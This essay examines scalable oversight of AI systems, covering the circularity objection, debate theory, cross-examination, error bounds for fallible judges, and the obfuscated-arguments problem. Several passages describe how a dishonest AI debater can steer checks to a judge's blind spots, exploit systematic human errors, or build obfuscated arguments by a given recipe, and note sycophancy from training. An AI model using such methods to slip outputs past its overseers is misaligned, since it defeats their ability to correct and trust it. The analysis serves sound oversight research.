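# Can an overseer verify AI outputs with tools that require the ability being checked?

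## Can you check work you could not do yourself?

An overseer is the person or system that decides whether an AI system's outputs are acceptable, such as whether an answer is true, a program is safe to run, or a piece of research is sound. This is manageable when the overseer knows the subject about as well as the AI system does. It is much harder when the system writes more code than anyone can read, or argues about a field the overseer never studied. Researchers have proposed several tools for these cases, known collectively as scalable oversight. In debate, two AI systems argue against each other and a judge gives the verdict. A critic is an AI system that reports flaws in another system's output. Other proposals use AI systems that people have already checked to check further ones, or require a proof that a computer can verify step by step.

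Developers also need overseers for training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses from a model and say which they prefer. Typically, a second model learns to predict those preferences, and the first model is then trained to produce responses that the second scores highly. This turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant, as Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Position*, but sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) persists. Another language model can grade in place of people, but this introduces other biases, such as favoring longer answers or the grader's own output. Either way, training rewards the grader's approval, which is only as reliable as the grader's ability to recognize the truth. If an overseer keeps making the same mistake, training therefore teaches the model to produce the bad answers she approves.

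### The circularity objection

There is a simple argument that none of these tools can help the overseer who needs them:

1. To use a tool's report, the overseer must judge whether the report is sound.
2. Judging whether the report is sound takes the same ability as judging the output itself.
3. The overseer uses the tool only because she lacks that ability.
4. So she cannot judge the report, and the tool adds nothing.

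This is the circularity objection. Its first premise is hard to deny, since an overseer who accepts every report without judging it has handed the decision over to the tool. She may have good reasons to trust the tool in general, but then she has judged the tool. The third premise describes her situation, so whether the objection succeeds depends on the second, the same-ability premise.

The same-ability premise is false as a universal claim. Someone who doesn't know how to factor numbers can still check that 8,051 = 83 × 97 by multiplying. This one case refutes the objection as a general proof that tools are useless, but it does very little to show that any given tool works. The premise may still be true, or mostly true, for a particular tool and task, since judging the tool's report may take a large part of the missing ability. The residual judgement is whatever a checking method still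 requires the overseer to judge correctly without help. Evaluating a tool therefore requires finding out how large its residual judgement is and whether real overseers get it right.

### Doctors, quacks and rival experts

Plato raises this worry in the *Charmides* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1927). Critias defines temperance as a "science of science", a knowledge of knowledge that belongs to no particular subject. Socrates asks what use it would be, since people know health by medicine, harmony by music and building by the builder's art. A man who has only the general science can tell that somebody knows something, but not what that person knows.

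To tell a real doctor from a pretender, this man would have to look at cases of health and disease and ask whether what the doctor says about them is true and what he does is right. Socrates gets Critias to agree that nobody could pursue either question without knowing medicine. The examiner would therefore have to be a doctor himself, since craftsmen can recognise only others in their own craft. Socrates later allows a smaller benefit, that a man with the general science will examine other people more surely in subjects he has learnt himself. On this account, skill at weighing arguments improves a check the overseer could already make, but it cannot replace missing knowledge.

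But the argument has a gap, because Socrates considers only whether the doctor's words and acts are correct by the standards of medicine. He doesn't consider whether the doctor's patients get well. Their families can see that without knowing any medicine, although it is only a rough guide to the doctor's skill, since many people recover untreated.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, starts from the same passage and works through what else a layperson could go on. His novice faces two experts who contradict each other. The novice has no time or ability to become an expert, and no opinions in the field that he would trust to settle the matter. Goldman lists five possible sources of evidence:

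- the arguments each expert gives for her own view and against her rival's
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals of the two by "meta-experts", including formal credentials
- signs of interest or bias
- the experts' past track records

The experts' arguments are of limited help to a novice because many of their premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that they belong to the field and the novice cannot tell whether they are true or how well they support the conclusion. He can sometimes judge how the experts perform in debate. Suppose one expert rebuts every piece of evidence her opponent offers, while the opponent never rebuts hers. The novice cannot check the rebuttals, but he can take the pattern as a sign, though not a conclusive one, that the first expert knows more. Goldman treats quick, smooth replies as much weaker signs, because coaching produces them too. A human judge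 who watches two AI systems debate a subject she does not know is in much the same position as the novice.

Agreement is trickier than it looks, and here Goldman does the probability. Let X stand for one expert's believing a hypothesis H, and Y for a second expert's believing it. How far the two beliefs together should move the novice depends on this ratio:

$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not-}H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not-}H)}$$

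The left-hand fraction is the evidence from the first expert alone. The right-hand fraction is what the second expert adds, and it equals 1 whenever he is as likely to agree with the first when she is wrong as when she is right. For example, if the first expert believes H 90% of the time when it is true and 30% of the time when it is false, her belief multiplies the odds of H by 3. A second expert who agrees with her 80% of the time in both cases leaves that factor at 3. One who agrees 80% of the time when she is right and 20% when she is wrong raises it to 12. A guru's thousand unquestioning followers therefore add nothing, and the same holds for asking a language model its opinion many times. Liu and colleagues point out that if training has planted an error consistently, every sample reproduces it. Credentials have this problem too, because on Goldman's account they amount to agreement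 with the people who awarded them.

Bias is often easier for an outsider to see. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader can use that finding without knowing any oncology. Looking for bias stops helping when a whole field shares it.

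Goldman thinks track records may be the best source of evidence, and his account of them fills the gap in Socrates' argument. Some statements that only experts can judge at first can later be checked by anyone. In 2000, hardly anyone could say whether Santa Fe would see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day can check. If an expert keeps getting such things right, a novice can tell that she knows something without becoming an expert himself. Luck is a poor explanation when there are thousands of possible answers, as in choosing a medicine. Experts who have passed this kind of test can then train others or vouch for them, which gives the novice reason to trust experts he hasn't tested himself. Still, a juror cannot collect the track records of the two witnesses in front of him, and Goldman calls his own conclusion mixed.

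Most of this evidence is about the experts rather than the issue itself. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later challenge to the whole approach, describes the layperson's choice as one between trying to assess the issue and trying to assess the people who testify about it. It grants that Goldman and his successors had very good reasons to prefer assessing the people, since experts understand the issue so much better than a layperson does.

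Outsiders can use a track record only if they can read the results, and in some fields that may be impossible. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a field a cognitive island if only experts in it can recognise its experts. To be an island, a field must have no test that non-experts can read and no link to another field that has one. Axe-throwing fails the first condition, since anyone can see whether the axe hits the target. Particle physics meets the first condition, because laypeople can't interpret its results, but it fails the second. Nuclear engineers depend on particle physics, and anyone can tell whether a reactor works, so laypeople can come to trust the physicists through the engineers. Nguyen thinks morality and aesthetics are the most likely islands, and that philosophy may be one too. He also describes near-islands, where tests exist but are obscure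 or slow to arrive. His example, borrowed from the philosopher Elijah Millgram, is high finance before the mortgage crash.

Nguyen allows that experts can still be useful on a cognitive island. Somebody with a moderately reliable moral sense can pick a decent moral adviser, but somebody whose moral sense is badly off will probably pick a bad one, who makes it worse. This can happen even to people who are diligent and honest. He calls the result a runaway echo chamber. I think this is more worrying for AI oversight than the original objection, because the tool would make the overseer's judgment worse rather than just fail to improve it.

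 It would carry the overseer's own errors further.

### Is checking easier than producing?

People who reject the premise that checking work takes the same ability as doing it usually argue that recognising a right answer takes less ability than finding one. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike, who has led alignment research at OpenAI and at Anthropic, states the general principle that evaluation is easier than generation. For example, people are bad at finding all the bugs in a large code base, but if a second model points to a possible bug, deciding whether it is one is much easier than finding it would have been.

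Arithmetic gives the clearest example of work that is easier to check than to do. Someone who looks for the factors of 8,051 by trying the primes in order succeeds at the 23rd, which is 83. Checking that 83 times 97 is 8,051 takes one multiplication. If the question asked for prime factors, checking would take slightly more work, because the multiplication does not show that 83 and 97 are prime. The gap between finding factors and checking them grows quickly with the size of the number. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) uses the product of two 1,000-digit primes, which nobody can factor in practice, though a computer can check a proposed answer in a split second. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives sudoku and crosswords as everyday examples.

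The claim "this program has no flaw" covers every input the program could ever receive, so a checker has to search them all or find an argument that covers them all. The opposite claim, that the program has a flaw, is like the factoring problem, because one input that makes the program fail is enough to prove it. Much of the dispute depends on which of these claims the overseer has to accept. *LLM verification* (2025) lists things that take a lot of work to check, including whether code meets a specification, whether a human-written proof is sound and whether an academic paper is good. In each case, a single hidden fault can be enough to make the answer no.

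In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues against the general principle that checking a solution is easier than producing one. He traces the intuition to NP, which is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems are hard to solve, which can suggest that checking is always easier than solving. But NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it can't support a claim about problems in general. His counterexample is halting. Writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops.

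One reply in the comments under the post was that the overseer can send back a program she cannot follow and ask for a simpler one, or for a proof that it halts. Another commenter offered what he thought was a better example than halting. Anyone can multiply two primes, but checking that a large number is the product of exactly two primes means factoring it. Here too, the producer could hand over the two primes. Both checks get much easier if the producer has to supply evidence with the answer.

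Wentworth responded that the problem is adversaries. A system trying to get something past the overseer will look for cases that fool her, and she will not send those back. He argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error. The commenter he was answering conceded that proving arbitrary software secure is much harder than writing secure software, but said that delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching a fault. The commenter also asked for an example of a vulnerability that is hard to recognise even after somebody has pointed it out. Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice such examples even if they were common, and pointed to the unreliability of juries. The commenter answered that in software, running the attack can settle the question, and that the entries he had looked at in a contest for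 innocent-looking malicious code were fairly easy for laypeople to recognise once they had the explanation. Juries are weak evidence here, since they can go wrong for reasons other than failing to follow an argument.

A third participant pointed out that an AI system's reporting one real flaw after another does not give the overseer reason to believe that none remain. The exchange never resolved this point.

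Wentworth returned to the subject in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, which compares his view with that of Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of AI debate. He writes that most of the goods in his house turn out, on close study, to be bad in ways that he had not noticed and would have paid to avoid. Because he did not know what to look for, the makers had no reason to fix these problems. He expects the same when people delegate alignment research to AI systems. He also says he could not write down a test for whether a given refrigerator is the best one for him by his own long-term values, and that formally stating what he wants from a contractor's code would take as much work as writing the program.

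Commenters answered that a buyer wants something good enough for the effort he can spend, and that "choose a refrigerator" is not a problem in the technical sense, since nobody can describe a computation that would solve it. The second answer is correct but does not help the overseer much, because if she cannot say what she wants, an easy check of something else is of limited use to her. The most useful comment separates hard outputs that leave the reviewer unsure, which she can reject, from those that leave her sure when she has overlooked something. Only the second group is dangerous. So a policy of sending back whatever is unclear still depends on the overseer's judgement, because she has to know when she has not understood. That is very close to knowing what one knows and does not know, which Socrates argued a bare science of science cannot supply.

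### Four ways around the same-ability premise

A tool might escape the objection in four ways.

- It can leave the overseer a smaller judgement. A critic that names a faulty line asks for a verdict on that line, and in some theoretical forms of debate the judge checks a single step.
- It can leave her a different kind of judgement. Running an attack on a program replaces reading the code, just as driving the car replaces knowing about engines. With a machine-checked proof, she no longer has to follow the reasoning but does have to judge whether the formal statement says what she meant.
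- It can rest on a track record. She trusts the tool because its earlier reports, on questions whose answers later came out, were right.
- It can rest on an opponent's incentive. If a second system gains by exposing errors and has exposed none, its silence is evidence.

Each of these routes can fail in its own way. A small judgement helps only if the overseer is looking at the part that matters, and she usually has to rely on something other than her own knowledge to pick that part. A different kind of judgement may measure the wrong thing, as with Wentworth's household goods. A track record is evidence only about the kind of question that produced it, and the questions people most want AI help with are often ones whose answers do not become known later. An opponent's failure to object is weak evidence if the opponent shares the AI's blind spots (Goldman's point about followers), or if the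 judge would not have recognised the error when she heard it. Most actual tools combine these routes. Debate, for instance, relies on an opponent's incentive to find the error and on a smaller judgement to settle the dispute.

### Testing with people who do not know the answer

Experiments can partly answer whether overseers manage the residual judgement, but researchers can't score an overseer's verdict if nobody knows the right answer. The standard solution is sandwiching. Researchers pick questions that experts can answer and ordinary participants cannot. The participants work with the AI system and the oversight tool, without help from the experts, and give their verdicts. The researchers then score those verdicts, using the experts' answers as ground truth. The method is called sandwiching because, in the original picture, the AI system's ability lies between that of the non-experts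 and that of the experts.

*Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman's slides on debate research at New York University and Anthropic, describes debaters with an information or skill advantage over the judge, and its two test sets show the difference. QuALITY consists of multiple-choice questions about stories that take tens of minutes to read. The debaters have the whole story, while the judge sees only the short excerpts they choose to show. This is an access gap, because the judge could use the missing information if she saw it. GPQA consists of biology, physics and chemistry questions written by people with PhD-level training. Another specialist in the subfield can answer them, but people from other sciences find them hard even with tens of minutes and a search engine. Here the judge may have all the relevant information and still be worse than the AI at assessing it,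 which is a skill gap.

The circularity objection is much weaker when the judge lacks access rather than skill. A judge who can read can weigh a quotation from a story, so in the experiment she already has the ability that the same-ability premise says she lacks. She just needs someone to show her the right passage. If she lacks the skill, seeing the passage may change nothing. Success on hidden stories is therefore fairly weak evidence about subjects the judge does not understand, and Bowman leaves open what happens when even the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for any judge. Sandwiching cannot fully settle that either, because it tests only questions that some human expert can already answer.

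## Debate with a judge who checks a single step

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate for questions that a person can neither answer nor check without help. Two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them said the most useful true things. One debater's win is the other's loss. During training, the system debates a copy of itself, much as Go programs learn by playing themselves. They hope that honesty will be the winning strategy. After training, the system can give its opening answer without a debate.

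Debate works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat that as an empirical claim, which may hold for only some judges and subjects.

"AI safety via debate" uses the example of choosing where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge may feel sure after any of these statements and be wrong, so the debate stops only when a debater has nothing left to say that would change her mind. A debater who switches his answer to Hawaii partway through loses. The judge hears only one line of argument, which leaves out most of the considerations that bear on the choice. But if both debaters always made their best reply, its outcome is evidence about all the lines they could have taken. Similarly,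 an amateur who can't evaluate the moves of two Go professionals can still count the score at the end.

The 2018 paper includes one small experiment. Two programs saw a handwritten digit and argued about what it was. The judge was an image classifier that saw only the six pixels they revealed. With six random pixels, the classifier was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar chose the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time, although this fell to 74.4% if the liar did not have to name a false digit in advance. However, the debaters' advantage over the classifier was that they could see the whole image. The experimenters had trained the classifier to read digits from a few pixels, and the debaters could not fake a pixel.

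### How a weak judge can settle a very long computation

The argument that debate could also close a skill gap is mathematical. It replaces the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, which means its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If one AI system gives this program a solution to check, the program can settle problems in NP. Irving and colleagues show that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge that decides it correctly when two debaters play perfectly.

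PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the length of the question, with no limit on running time. It contains NP, and also perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. Solving such a problem directly may take exponentially many steps, far more than the judge could carry out.

Counting primes shows how the debaters get around this. There are six primes up to 16. Suppose Alice says there are seven. She has to split her count between the two halves of the range, and says there are four primes from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. The judge checks that four and three make seven. Since the total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong, and Bob points to 9–16, which really contains two. Alice splits that count into two primes from 9 to 12 and one from 13 to 16. Bob picks 9–12, and then 9–10, and Alice ends up claiming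 that 9 is prime, which the judge can check. Getting from 16 numbers to one took four splits, and starting from a million would take only 20.

The same method works for any computation that fits in a polynomial amount of memory. Alice claims that the computation, run for $2^{100}$ steps, ends in "yes". She writes down the contents of the memory at the halfway point, and Bob says which half contains a mistake. They repeat this on the half he picks. After 100 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge carries out. Bob can always find a false half if Alice's original claim was false, but not if it was true and she has described each midpoint correctly.

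A judge can also use debate to check claims like "this program has no flaw". Bob has to produce an input that makes the program fail. If he plays perfectly and can't produce one, no such input exists.

Irving and colleagues call all this an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE. Their simple halving game also fails to catch Alice cheating when the computation involves chance, because she can choose the random outcomes so that each step looks plausible but the end result is extremely unlikely.

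### Cross-examination

The halving game can take many rounds, and human judges have limited time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines how much of a debate the judge has to read. It defines the Debate Query Complexity (DQC) of a function as the smallest number of bits, from the input and the debate together, that a judge can read and still reach the right verdict whatever the dishonest debater does.

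The main technique is cross-examination. The question takes the form of a circuit, a network of gates that each turn two bits into one. An AND gate outputs 1 if both inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1. Everyone knows how the gates connect. Suppose Alice claims the circuit's final output is 0, and Bob claims it is 1.

1. Alice writes down the value of every gate in the circuit.
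2. Bob either accepts this or names one gate whose value does not follow from its two inputs. (If Alice has written 1 for the final gate, contradicting her own claim, he can point to that.)
3. The judge looks up the gate Bob named, reads the value Alice gave for it and the values of its two inputs, and checks whether they fit.

If the real output is 1 and Alice writes 0, the value she wrote for at least one gate doesn't follow from that gate's inputs, because otherwise her final value would be 1. Bob names that gate and wins. If the real output is 0 and Alice has written every value correctly, any gate Bob names will pass the check.

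The judge reads Bob's message, which takes $\log_2(\text{size})$ bits to name one gate, and then three values. So

$$DQC(f) \le \log_2(\text{size}) + 3,$$

where size is the number of gates in a circuit that computes $f$. A circuit with $2^{20}$ gates, a little over a million, needs 20 bits for the gate's number and 3 for the values. The judge reads at most 23 bits of the million or so that Alice wrote. Making the circuit a thousand times larger adds about ten more. To do her part, the judge needs to know how an AND gate works and how to find her place in a diagram.

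Brown-Cohen and colleagues then apply the technique to the judge. In any debate with an efficient judge, the judge's own reasoning is a computation, so Alice can write that out too and Bob can name one bad step in it. This gives their main theorem:

$$\mathsf{PSPACE/poly} = \{f : DQC(f) \le O(\log n)\}.$$

Here $n$ is the length of the input, and "/poly" means that the judge may also use a polynomially long advice string that depends only on that length. Efficient debates can decide exactly the problems for which the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to $\log n$. She can't do much better, since any function that depends on all of its input bits requires her to read at least $\log_2 n$ bits.

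The paper puts the number of queries at around 20 for a million-bit input, but that is the minimum, because $O(\log n)$ hides a constant. If the judge's original reasoning would have taken $n^3$ gates, the bound for the same input is about 63 queries, which is still very little to read.

### What the proofs assume

The judge in cross-examination relies on a circuit diagram that everyone accepts before the debate begins. Most questions people want to ask an AI system have no such diagram. Somebody would have to break a question like "is this research plan sound?" into steps and decide whether those steps together answer it, which may take much of the expertise the judge lacks. The known structure is also much of the reason the judge has so little to read. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives an exponential lower bound on the number of queries needed to find a flawed sub-claim when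 a protocol can query human judgments but has no information about how people reach them.

The proofs also assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds the wrong gate if there is one. A real system might be fairly sure that a conclusion is false without being able to identify which of a million steps fails, and a dishonest opponent could deliberately build arguments that create this problem. These are called obfuscated arguments, and the next section covers them.

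Finally, the judge must be right about the last step. In the 2018 proofs she has limited time but never makes a mistake. That assumption is reasonable when the last step is a single AND gate, but much less so when it is a human judgment, such as whether a summary is misleading. Some later work does include human judgments. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) studies a version of cross-examination, from earlier work by Brown-Cohen and others, that also allows for chance. Alice states the probability of each next bit, and if the debaters disagree about a probability, the judge settles it with the help of an oracle, a source she can query for answers. But as Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, formal analyses of this kind treat the human's answers as defining what is correct, which rules out human error by definition.

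### Steering the debate to where the judge is wrong

A judge who is nearly always right may not be good enough, because the debaters choose which final claim she checks. Suppose a debate could end at any of a million final claims, and she judges 99% of them correctly. She would be wrong one time in a hundred if the claim were picked at random, but the debaters can pick from 10,000 claims that she gets wrong.

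In cross-examination, a dishonest Alice can put her one false step where the judge will mistake it for a correct one. Bob identifies that step, but the judge sees nothing wrong with it, so Alice wins even though Bob did everything the proof requires. A dishonest Bob has an easier job, because he only needs a correct step that the judge will take for a mistake.

Alice can't use all of the 10,000, because her false step also has to change the final answer, but she needs only one. Suppose a mistake at any of 500 steps would change the answer, and the judge has an independent 1% chance of missing the mistake at each. The chance that none of the 500 is a blind spot is $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%. Alice still has to know where the blind spots are, but training could teach her this without anyone intending it, since it rewards whatever wins.

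How much a judge's mistakes matter depends on whether they repeat. If a judge errs at random 10% of the time, asking her five times independently and taking the majority answer brings the error rate below 1%. If she has a misconception, she will give the same wrong answer every time, and so will colleagues who share it. This is why *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which sets out what developers would have to show before relying on debate, predicts that random errors will average out over training but treats systematic ones as a concern. It does not specify how low the systematic error has to be, and it predicts that getting good human input will be one of the most difficult parts of the safety case.

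Systematic human errors can do damage even if nobody steers towards them. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) models the human as an oracle that the debate consults at the ends of its branches. In a comment, Irving describes debate as a quick way to evaluate a large computation that would take exponential time to work through branch by branch. If people's biases make the full computation give a wrong answer, a perfect debate will reach the same wrong answer. He is particularly concerned about using such methods to oversee automated safety research, because people like to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

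### Error bounds for a checker who makes mistakes

Zhang and colleagues let the human be wrong and work out what can still be guaranteed. They drop the second debater. A single AI system defends a claim, a person checks details of it over several rounds, and any failed check ends the review with a rejection. Two numbers describe each round:

- $q$ is the highest probability that a false claim passes the check when the person carries it out correctly.
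- $c$ is the lowest probability that the person does carry it out correctly.

A false claim fails at least whenever the person checks correctly and the check exposes the problem, which happens with probability at least $c(1-q)$. So it passes a round with probability at most

$$\bar q = 1 - c(1-q),$$

and it passes $n$ rounds with probability at most $\bar q^{\,n}$. A true claim can also fail, through a slip by the person or a poor answer from the AI. If $a$ is the lowest probability that an honest AI answers adequately, a true claim survives $n$ rounds with probability at least $(ac)^n$. More rounds therefore give better protection against false claims but less assurance that true ones get through.

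One of their examples is checking an AI system's answer to a matrix multiplication, $AB = C$. Instead of doing the multiplication, the person draws a random vector of zeros and ones, multiplies it by $B$ and then by $A$, and compares the result with $C$ times the same vector. If $C$ is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, so $q = 0.5$. Take $a = c = 0.99$ in every round. Then $\bar q = 1 - 0.99 \times 0.5 = 0.505$, which gives:

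| Checks | False claim accepted, at most | True claim accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.5% | 92.3% |
| 5 | 3.3% | 90.4% |
| 6 | 1.7% | 88.6% |

Exactly five checks are needed to accept no more than 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones. Zhang and colleagues use slightly different values and also arrive at five. They compare this with multiplying the matrices directly, once. Direct multiplication is an exact check, but they assume a person completes it without a slip only about 94% of the time, so it misses the 5% target. Several easy checks can therefore beat one hard check, though the comparison depends on numbers they chose. When they halve the assumed mental load of direct multiplication, it also meets both targets.

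In their other example, an AI system proposes a conference schedule that has to satisfy 100 requirements, and the organizer checks one requirement at random per round. A schedule with a single conflict passes a correct check 99% of the time. With $c = 0.9$, $\bar q$ is 0.991, and she needs 332 passed checks to get the risk of accepting a bad schedule below 5%. The guaranteed chance that a good schedule survives 332 such checks is $0.9^{332}$, which is practically zero. If she never made mistakes, she could check all 100 requirements once and know whether the schedule was good. Random checks are weak here because a single conflict violates only one of the 100 requirements, which Bob would have to find in a debate.

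The bound on $c$ must hold after every possible course of the conversation, including one in which the AI gives accurate answers but words them so that they are hard to check. That case is the steering problem again, with one AI system instead of two. Zhang and colleagues say that a success rate averaged over people, rounds or tasks is not evidence for such a bound. Nobody has yet tested whether people can do these checks reliably enough.

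They also ran simulations in which a weaker language model took the person's place and chose what to challenge. On 198 of the GPQA science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 15% of the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6's wrong initial answers without revision, and 67% of its right ones. On multiple-choice questions from the harder Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 32% of the wrong ones and 25% of the right ones, so its approval was no longer a sign that an answer was correct. The model was not following any prescribed checks, so this doesn't test the theorems, but it suggests that letting a judge ask whatever she likes cannot replace checks with a known chance of exposing an error.

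### What if the judge doesn't understand the concepts?

So far the judge has understood the last step, even if she sometimes gets it wrong, but she can sometimes check a step whose terms she doesn't know. Irving and colleagues consider a proof thousands of pages long, in a field of mathematics the judge has never seen. Alice says that the first mistake is a certain lemma on page 1729. The debaters narrow this down until they agree on three premises: the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, forgetful functors are unique, and left adjoints are unique. They disagree only on whether it follows that the free functor is unique. A judge who doesn't know what a functor is can still see that it follows, and rule against Alice.

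They expect this example to leave readers uneasy, with good reason. A mathematician would want to add that left adjoints are unique only up to isomorphism, and the judge cannot notice such an omission unless a debater raises it. The method also needs concepts that people can handle mechanically, like symbols in a formula. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that human reasoning constantly uses concepts that nobody can formalize, and that debates about these are harder.

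Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, defended debate against a critic on this point in an online discussion. The critic imagined an inventor who claims to have a box that produces electricity forever. You tell your boss that perpetual motion machines are impossible, but your boss doesn't know the concept. The inventor plugs a device into the box, the device works, and your boss is convinced.

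Shah answered by breaking the claim into parts. Energy can't be created or destroyed, electricity is a form of energy, the box has no infinite source of energy, and so it can't produce electricity forever. The inventor has to dispute one of these, and the debate continues on that one alone. The boss doesn't need to understand the others, since the point of debate is to get good verdicts without first teaching the judge the subject. If the inventor disputes the conservation of energy, Shah suggested, the debate could move to how often people have tested the law and what scientists think of it. Appealing to what scientists think amounts to Goldman's agreement among experts, and a judge can't use that when an AI system knows something that no human expert has accepted. Shah thought a larger debate could probably manage without appeals to authority, but found it harder to say what that debate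 would look like.

The critic then asked what happens if the boss wants to know what energy is and doesn't understand any explanation. Shah replied that he didn't much mind if debate failed in that case. He thinks debate that scales without limit depends on a universality assumption, which rules out concepts that the judge could never understand. Even if the assumption is false, he doesn't expect the gap in understanding to be that large once the judge has unlimited time and explanation. He would also want developers to proceed in small steps so that the judge is never far behind the debaters. The critic thought that gaps of this size already exist between people. Shah answered that human arguments are far more limited in time, and that people in them are usually trying to make each other understand, which debate does not require.

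Shah's reply contains two arguments. The first is that the judge doesn't need the concepts when she can check a step by its form, and the theorems support this. The second covers steps she can't check that way, and it relies on her being able to learn the concepts, which no theorem establishes. A judge with unlimited time for explanations is also very different from one who reads 23 bits.

### The same-ability premise after the theorems

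For formal computations, these results refute the same-ability premise. A judge who understands AND and OR gates can settle questions that she could not work out in a lifetime. This goes well beyond the factoring example, because many of these questions have no known short proof that one system could show her.

The theorems don't refute the premise for the questions people worry about, but they do change what one would have to show. The judge can know far less than the debaters, but she has to be right about any step they might choose, and someone has to have broken the question into the right steps. An expert who assesses answers directly can be useful at 99% accuracy if nobody is choosing questions to exploit her weaknesses. A debate judge might have a much easier task and still fail at the same accuracy, because a dishonest debater needs only one claim that she gets wrong.

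## Arguments too large to refute, and protocols that limit them

Neither human debaters nor AI systems have the unlimited computing power that the proofs give Bob. In 2019, a team at OpenAI began staging debates between people to see whether the honest debater would win anyway. They found ways to fix most of the problems that came up, but could not fix one of them: a dishonest debater can often build an argument that her opponent knows is wrong but cannot find the flaw in.

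### Debates between people about physics

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates in which two people who knew some physics argued before a judge who didn't, one for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need a careful grasp of concepts but little mathematics. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts (it stays the same). The team had also tried questions about texts that only the debaters could read in full, but chose physics partly because its concepts are unfamiliar and confusing to the judge. The physics debates therefore test a gap in skill rather than in access to information.

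The goal was for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. In the first debates, debaters took turns writing whatever they liked, up to 350 characters at a time, and workers hired online read the transcripts. These workers tended to rush, but the debates stayed unreliable even with smart, motivated judges who could interact with the debaters and spent about an hour on a question.

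Barnes and Christiano's later *Debate update* explains how they screened judges. They accepted people who got five out of five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics problem wrong. These judges could follow an argument but didn't know the subject, which put them in the same position as the overseer in the circularity objection.

Dishonest debaters dodged questions or pretended not to understand them, so the team introduced rounds that each dealt with a single disputed claim. Dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguity. In a debate about an iceberg with air inside it, one wrote that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air, and she used whichever meaning suited the part under attack. The ice alone does displace more water, but the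 water spills over only if the ice and air together displace more. The team therefore let the honest debater question a copy of his opponent, saved when she wrote the sentence, that doesn't know which part he plans to attack. Nobody can copy a human debater, so the team had people go back to that point and replay the debate.

In a podcast interview with Filan (2021), Beth Barnes pointed out that a judge who hears two physicists accuse each other of a mistake can only guess which accusation to pursue, while the debaters know which mistake is real. So a debater who wants to choose the next topic has to give up a small part of her score. She regains it if she is honest and reaches the flaw, but not if she is dishonestly attacking a sound argument.

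### Knowing that an argument is wrong but not where

This arrangement works only if the honest debater knows where the flaw is. Barnes did not know when she played both sides of a debate about whether two pipes would squirt water equally far. She believed that without friction they had to, because otherwise somebody could build a perpetual motion machine. For the other side, she used Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. This seemed to imply that one pipe had higher pressure and would therefore squirt water further. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure that this argument was wrong but could not point to the mistake.

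A judge might still have preferred the perpetual-motion argument, since it is simpler. But Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to rule on one very small claim rather than weigh two whole arguments against each other, because they thought this was more likely to work in subjects the judge doesn't understand.

Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem. An obfuscated argument is a false argument whose flaw neither the honest debater nor the judge can find with reasonable effort. The debater who makes it doesn't need to know where the flaw is either.

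They give a recipe in formal logic. Suppose Alice has to defend a statement F, which both debaters know to be false. She picks a statement A that both of them think is 50% likely to be true, and makes two claims:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, the second claim is false because F is false. If A is false, the first claim is false, and the second counts as true because its condition isn't met. Bob knows this, but he doesn't know which claim to attack. Alice can support each claim with two more built in the same way, and again exactly one of the four is false. After 20 rounds of splitting, there are 1,048,576 claims, only one of which is false. To find it, Bob has to pick the half with the false claim 20 times in a row. He would do so if he had unlimited computing power, but if he has to guess, his chance is less than one in a million.

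The recipe is looser for arguments in ordinary language. The dishonest debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if her answer is right, about 50% likely to be true if her answer is wrong, and similar to what an honest debater would say. She argues that the sub-claim is true and that it supports her answer, then repeats this for each part. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could build such arguments for every physics question they were studying.

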